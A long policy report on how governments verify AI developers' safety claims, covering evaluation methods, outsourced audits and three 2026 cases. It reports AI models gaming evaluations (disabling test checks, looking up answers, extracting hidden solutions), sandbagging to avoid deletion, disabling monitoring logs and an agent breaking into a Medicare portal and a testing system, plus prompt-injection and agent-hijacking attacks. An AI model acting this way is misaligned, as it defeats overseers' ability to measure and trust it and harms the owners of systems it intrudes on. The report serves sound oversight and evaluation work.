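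AI-assisted reading is the only one of these methods that covers every page without removing anything. A language model can read a hundred-page report in minutes, list each test where monitoring failed, and compare the developer's explanations with those in earlier reports. It could also read all 200 transcripts, so it would be more likely than a small random sample to find the three runs. Specialists would then check the passages it flagged against the original.

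Such a tool also makes mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a set of documents contains 1,000 passages, of which 5 are important. The tool has a 90% chance of finding each important passage and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Staff would have to read about 54 passages instead of 1,000, but the tool would have a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five important ones. The tool also cannot flag a test that the developer left out of the report.

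An office that used a developer's model to read that developer's report would be relying on the company it was supervising. A report could also contain hidden text that instructs the model to ignore certain passages. Because the documents are confidential, the office should run the model on its own secure computers. It should also compare the results with those of a model from another company.

It should also test the tool on old reports whose problems its specialists already know, with a few invented ones added, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Staff should keep reading a random sample of the passages the tool did not flag. Otherwise they would learn what it had missed only after something had gone wrong.

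## Checking developers' claims with government staff or outside experts

After an analyst finds the passage about the disabled logging tool, the office still has to find out whether the developer's explanation is true. It can read the report for contradictions, rerun the developer's test, or design a new test. The checks that take less work miss errors that the more demanding ones can catch.

### Three depths of checking

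An analyst who knows the subject can check a report for internal consistency using only the report and the developer's earlier disclosures. The analyst compares the summary with the appendices, recalculates percentages and looks for explanations that have changed since the last report. In the logging example, if the summary states that no model interfered with monitoring, page 94 contradicts it. But a developer that is dishonest or has misunderstood its own results can still write a consistent report.

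Re-running a test shows whether the reported result is real. The office needs the model, the test questions, the scoring software and the exact settings, because small differences in settings can change a score. CAISI noted in a 2026 evaluation that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thought the likely causes were differences in instructions, scaffolding and limits on how much text a model may process. An office that gets a lower score than the developer should compare settings before it suspects dishonesty.

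Rare behaviour takes many runs to reproduce. The model in the example disabled its logging in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%. If that is the true rate, an office that repeats the test 20 times has a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 200 runs, the chance is 95%.

Repeating the developer's test exactly would also copy any fault in the test software, so the office could see the logging stop and still not know whether the model or a fault caused it. To separate the two explanations, the testers could rebuild the environment with their own software and run the same tasks with a fast logging tool and a deliberately slow one. If the model disables only the slow tool, a software fault becomes an unlikely explanation.

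The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team checking one model.

| Check | Access | Time | Computing power | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for consistency | The report and earlier disclosures | Days | An ordinary computer | Knowledge of the subject and of how developers run tests |
| Re-running a test | The model, questions, scoring software and settings | Days to weeks | Enough for hundreds of runs, plus specialised chips if the office hosts the model | Software engineering |
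| Designing a new test | Ideally also a version without safeguards and the model's full reasoning | Weeks to months | Several times more, to try different setups and versions of each task | Evaluation design and expertise in the danger tested |

### Assessments of public models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much a new test can add. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the model with open weights, so anyone can download it. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind.

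CAISI ran the model on cloud servers, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out mistakes in its setup. It then compared models on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to the list beforehand, so it could not pick benchmarks by their results. Two were not public: a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

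| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, public science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software repairs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's selection of hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public software tasks | 44% | 60% | 78% |

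DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 or 7 percentage points on the two public benchmarks and by more than 30 on the others. One possible reason is that its training data included material resembling the public questions. Another is that the best models score so highly on the public tests that there is little room for a gap.

CAISI combined the scores using a method from research on school examinations, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If *a* is a model's ability and *d* a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)). CAISI estimated ability at 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

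CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026. The model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Tests by the UK institute, AISI, gave a similar result. In hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

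The agreement is useful because CAISI has an interest in the outcome. NIST describes its successor's official remit as both assessing "adversary" systems and promoting American dominance of technical standards. Choosing the benchmarks in advance reduced the scope for bias, and CAISI did report results that favoured the Chinese developer. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on cost, performance and security. But in 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

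According to NIST (2026), GLM-5.2's safeguards also appeared potentially more robust than those of other Chinese open-weight models. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards, so any difference matters mainly to people who use the model through a company's service.

CAISI needed no confidential disclosure for any of this work. The assessments are good evidence that its staff can test a model, but they are little help in judging how well CAISI handles what American developers give it privately.

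### Tests that relied on confidential access

The public learns about confidential tests mostly from the developers. OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with the two governments describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its defences against biological misuse.

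These findings are substantial, but the developer decides which ones to credit in public. If a system card lists three repaired flaws, readers cannot tell whether testers reported three or thirty. The GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable cards do not mention CAISI, which may have found nothing or may have reported problems that the companies left out. According to Transformer, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026, although the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on 17 July.

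An institute can publish a general finding without revealing any company's secrets. The UK institute, AISI, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of unreleased models to warn that several properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening. Other governments can act on that warning without knowing which developer's model caused the most concern.

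The British and American institutes have also tested models together, and NIST lists joint work before a model's release in 2024 and another joint exercise in 2026. In the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, the American side found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. Joint testing lets each institute check whether a result holds up on the other's questions, so a weakness in one set is less likely to mislead both. It depends on both governments having the model at the same time. The White House request of September 2026 prevented this until October, when the administration reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

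### Cheating and short testing windows

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test measures. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. They used an AI tool to search CAISI's old transcripts and found models looking up solutions online, disabling the checks in software tests, and crashing a server when the task was to exploit a specific flaw in it.

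| Benchmark | What models did | Minimum share of all runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers to hacking challenges online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target server | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too small to affect a conclusion, but the CVE-Bench rate is large enough to matter. If a model could solve 10% of the CVE-Bench tasks without cheating, cheating at that rate would raise its score by almost half. Cheating can also distort comparisons between models. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 looked up answers in three cases, o3 in one, and the other models it examined in none.

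AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports a later study of hacking tests. According to CyberScoop, it covered three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat at least some of the time, though the more capable models did not clearly do so more often. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so testers who read only the reasoning would miss some cases.

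In one test, the institute accidentally gave the model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute believes it could have worked against a less secure system.

A model can invalidate an entire evaluation by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on which cheating attempts it detected and how it counted them.

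The remedy is to read the transcripts, but this is slow. The UK institute reviews them manually for every capability evaluation it publishes. If a test produces 500 transcripts and each takes 30 minutes to read, one person would need more than six weeks, which is longer than the 30 days of government access in the White House order. An AI monitor can pick out suspicious transcripts, as the institute's does, but it will miss some. The institute warns that if developers release models faster, outside testers may not have time for the checks needed for a reliable result.

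Safety precautions also take time. During a British hacking test that the institute reported in August 2026, AI agents acted against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the incident and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The tighter controls it then introduced make the tests safer but may make them less realistic.

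### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested and change their behaviour, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test. They hid a note in the material warning that any model with a high score would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then failed the test on purpose. The experiment shows that a highly capable model can get a low score, but because the note made the situation artificial, it does not show how often a model would underperform in an ordinary government test.

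Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Researchers could then look for signs that the model recognises a test even if it never mentions this in its answers. Developers have reason to resist because such access exposes more of their technology. An office would also need researchers who can interpret what they find, and few people have that skill.

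Testers rely partly on what developers tell them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased METR's confidence in the results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This is reasonable for a non-profit that cannot compel anyone to answer, but it means that part of the check depended on the honesty of the company being examined. The EU AI Office could ask similar questions in a formal request and fine the company for misleading answers.

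### Tests that models outgrow

AI models quickly come to pass nearly every task in a test, and the test can then no longer be used to tell which model is best. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, based on how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. In early 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the suite, which left few very long tasks to narrow the estimate.

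METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the original tasks, the time horizon of leading models had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate it nearly triples in six months. An office that spends half a year building a test must therefore design it for models well beyond those it can examine at the start. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would also require 3,200 hours of skilled labour before any model attempted them.

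METR's horizon estimates come from tasks with answers that a computer can check, but people have to judge many important abilities, such as choosing a promising line of research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful. The November results also cover only public models, and developers may have stronger ones that would sooner become too capable for the new tasks to measure.

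### Who picks, pays and instructs outside experts

Few governments can keep up with this work alone. The EU can consult a scientific panel, and national institutes share some testing through an international network, but most offices will also have to use experts from companies, non-profits or research centres. How far they can rely on the results depends on who chose the experts, who pays them and who decides what they examine.

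| Arrangement | Who picks the expert | Who pays | Who sets the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's chemistry test | The government and Scale, by agreement | Each side covers its own costs | The government chose the subject |
| METR's tests of unreleased models | The developer decides whether to give access | Mainly METR's donors | METR, within the access it gets |
| Federally funded research centre | The government | The government | The government |
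| Licensed auditor under a draft US bill | Presumably the developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | The licensing rules and the contract |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Mainly the contract |

Scale AI, an American company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed DualChem under a research agreement with the US centre. DualChem is a benchmark of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

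Under this type of agreement, the government can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner. This suits an office with a small budget, but it makes the partner's other customers a greater concern. Scale sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, so a firm that Meta partly owns wrote a government test of Meta and its rivals. The centre can reduce the risk of bias by writing some of the questions itself and not showing them to Scale.

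METR chooses its own methods but depends on developers for access, and developers can limit what it publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. A government that relies on such an assessment should insist on reading the full version.

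The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors and compares this plan to FedRAMP, a federal programme in which independent assessors examine cloud services and government agencies make the final decision. The federation's plan is stricter, because under FedRAMP the cloud company usually hires its own assessor.

A draft bill by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the US centre license organisations to audit AI models, as Transformer reported. The largest developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would let the government exclude incompetent auditors if the centre knew enough to recognise them.

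The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, does not require licensing. In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadline carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before agreeing on the standards those auditors should apply, and a company could write a contract that denies its auditor access to its riskiest internal models.

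Who pays auditors can strongly affect how truthfully they report, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

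Frontier models are much harder to measure than chimney smoke, and there are so few qualified AI auditors that assigning them at random would offer little variety. But the six companies could pay into a common fund and let a government office choose each company's auditor. The office should also receive the full audit reports, since officials can't use a report that goes only to the company.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

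Even a well-designed arrangement can weaken the agency that uses it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work certifying that new aircraft are safe. About 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

The FAA delegated more work as development of the 737 MAX progressed. Certification plans set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. According to the US transportation department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

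The aircraft included MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. In the original design, it worked only at high speed and could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, although a faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

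A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Supervisors who do little of the detailed work have fewer chances to learn how a design behaves, so they may not notice when a delegated item has become dangerous enough to take back. This resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described in companies that stop investing in a field.

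The Boeing employees who did the work also had conflicting obligations to their employer and the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Delegation was not the only cause of the failure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a larger FAA team might have believed them too.

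### How to supervise delegated work

Defenders of delegation reply that no agency can do everything itself. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary found the certification system effective and supported keeping delegation. Congress kept it, but passed a law that year requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and penalising managers who interfere with those employees.

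Governments also have reason to use outside experts to check AI developers' claims. An institute of 200 people cannot employ leading specialists in every danger, and an outside laboratory may already have the biologists and equipment a test requires. But the FAA could supervise its delegates against detailed technical standards developed over decades. AI evaluators have few such standards, so outside experts make more of the important judgements on their own, and the office supervising them needs more expertise to question those judgements.

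The office should decide for itself which tests to delegate and reconsider that decision whenever a developer changes the model, since a design change turned MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, from a minor feature into a deadly one. Outside testers should be able to contact the office's specialists directly, without going through the developer or their own managers.

The office should also repeat some of the outside work. Suppose contractors carry out 20 evaluations a year and the office repeats 4 of them, chosen at random only after the results arrive. If 5 of the 20 contain serious errors that a repeat would expose, the office has a 72% chance of catching at least one. Its staff would also keep running complete tests, which gives them the experience they need to judge the other 16.

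## Turning a disclosure into a decision: three cases from 2026

A confirmed finding has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In September Australia learned that an AI agent had broken into one of its health portals, and in December American and British agencies warned of weaknesses in widely used encryption. In all three cases, officials depended on information that a developer had first or understood better than they did. Enough is now public to trace who knew what and who made the decisions.

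### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter" requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad and also treats giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

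Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so the order about foreigners led it to disable both models for everyone, including American customers. The models had been out for only a few days, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities and that officials were worried about reported methods of "jailbreaking" the models, or bypassing their safeguards. Thomas and colleagues describe a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

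The two concerns are related, because a foreign intelligence service could also use a jailbreak. But the order was poorly suited to the problem, since a jailbreak works for any user and a foreign agent can use an American's account. The direct remedy was to repair the safeguards, and the order's restrictions on Anthropic's foreign staff may have excluded some of the engineers who could do that.

CAISI, the US testing centre, was the government office best equipped to judge the danger. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. These evaluations appear to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury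 Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the order, apparently had less influence. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, and none of them worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The procedure therefore did not require Lutnick to hear technical objections.

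Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The department first allowed a release to specific trusted partners, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, according to DW.

Reports differ on why officials lifted the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says they did so after Anthropic added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances led to the decision. If new safeguards were enough, officials could have asked for them before 12 June, although a company probably fixes problems faster when its best products are offline.

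### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It limited access under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default but was the best route to wider access. The administration later approved the release, and CAISI was again only peripherally involved, according to Transformer.

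Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that Executive Order 14409, which promised voluntary testing, actually established involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress also describes the result as a de facto licensing system. After the government showed that it could take a model off the market, the next developer complied with its request.

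The legal basis for such a system is weak. According to a second article in Just Security, the executive order could not lawfully have required permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Export law already exists, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of it unprecedented, because Lutnick applied technology-transfer rules to people who merely use a model.

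A formal licensing law would normally set out the criteria, the deadline and the appeal process for developers. Axios' *AI+ Government* instead describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The lack of clear rules also makes testing harder. A CAISI analyst who does not know what would lead officials to block a model cannot design a test for it, and a decision-maker can easily dismiss a result that no rule refers to.

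Officials can reply that a new danger may require action before anyone has written rules for it. That is a fair defence of an emergency order on 12 June, but a weaker one in the case of GPT-5.6, because by then officials had had two weeks to tell developers what they were looking for.

### How advisers influence a decision

An adviser without formal power can influence a decision by attending the meetings where it is made, or by having a superior who does. The UK institute has had both advantages. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their systems. The institute also had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. CAISI is an office within NIST, part of the Commerce Department,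 so its findings pass through two layers of management before they reach the secretary.

However, Leung gave up the full-time post in September, and the next person in that job may not know the prime minister. A written procedure would last longer than personal access. For example, Congress could require the Commerce Department to attach the centre's assessment to any order that restricts a model, and to give reasons if it disagrees. In an emergency the department could act first, but the order would lapse unless the assessment followed within ten working days. The secretary would still decide, but Congress could later compare the decision with the evidence.

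The testers' low influence in June may not have been a mistake. Ministers and cabinet secretaries have to weigh military risks, relations with allies and economic costs, which a model evaluation does not measure. CAISI's findings on the two models are not public, so it may have agreed with Lutnick. According to the available accounts, officials did not have to consider CAISI's advice before deciding, but following it might not have changed the decision.

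### The weaknesses in cryptography

Browsers, banks and messaging apps use public-key cryptography to set up secure connections between computers that have never shared a secret. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

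In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. The companies said they had reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were or how long officials took to respond.

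The public learned of the disclosures on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA attributed this advice partly to discoveries reported by AI companies, according to the text reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). It also noted that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet therefore threatens messages sent today that must stay secret for ten years.

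The NSA could give useful advice without revealing the weaknesses because a plan to move to quantum-resistant encryption already existed, and the agency only had to urge people to carry it out faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the guidance told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and adopt a newer protocol for secure connections. An earlier executive order had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems already had to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027.

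#### Britain's confirmation

The NCSC responded the same day by urging British organisations to follow its own timetable. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, but he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

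The NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

It is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the result themselves or relied on American work. Either way, a highly sensitive finding reached London through the intelligence agencies less than three months after the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute. The two agencies had long-standing arrangements for sharing secrets, while the institute's access depended on newer agreements.

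#### A confusing public warning

On the day it issued its urgent advice, the NSA joined two other US bodies in saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages are compatible because military networks, unlike most websites, hold information that must stay secret for decades. But many readers noticed only that the messages seemed to conflict.

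Anthropic had made this worse by accident. On 30 November it published a separate, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Two days later the government told everyone to move quickly to those standards, without saying that its warning concerned something else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the published attack impractical. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

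NIST could have explained the difference, since it is responsible for civilian cryptography standards. It issued one short statement, on 3 December, in which it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private disclosures. People relied on hints instead. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

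On 5 December the companies and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued coordinated statements to calm the public. Caputo and colleagues describe the statements as an effort to avoid repeating the previous week's chaotic warnings.

Withholding the name of the algorithm protects systems that still use it, because attackers don't know where to look. But it also stops defenders from replacing the most vulnerable systems first. Soghoian fears a hurried upgrade of everything at once, which could take important systems offline. The case for secrecy is likely to weaken quickly. If two companies found the weaknesses independently within a few months, a third laboratory, possibly in another country, may find them soon.

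The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses, which outsiders cannot determine. According to a Reuters story carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. Constantin (2026) reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that these could include security clearances for researchers and a first look at findings for the government, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

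A right to see findings first would give the agency earlier warning. But if the rules led companies to stop looking for weaknesses, they would have fewer findings to report. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian case has the best public record, because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the events.

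| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach |
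| 24 September, Australian time | The public learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from another health agency but failed. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything. Albanese said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

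News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI reported it. The company had found the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs, then waited at least 29 days to report it. A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from that date, would have brought the news two weeks earlier. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued advice about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. It was apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

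OpenAI sent its report to an inbox for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" identified by a model, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. A security analyst could easily have taken this for an ordinary bug report, and Services Australia's staff handled it as one. They did so competently, and had validated the flaw and begun repairs by the second working day after they found the email.

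But the message also reported that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, and that news did not belong in a queue for bugs. Australia's AI Safety Institute could have asked why the agent did so and what else it had tried. Other agencies could have searched their logs. Three other government systems may have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). A rule sending any report of an intrusion by an AI agent to the national cyber coordinator on the same day would have removed most of the government's share of the delay.

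Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. He said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. A legal deadline for disclosure would address the longest part of the delay that a government can control, but it would not shorten the nine days of delay inside the government. The emails suggest that staff were also distracted by worry that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

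### Comparing the cases

| Question | Anthropic's models | Cryptography | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew in government? | CAISI, the Commerce Department and the White House | US agencies, then Britain's NCSC | Services Australia, then national officials |
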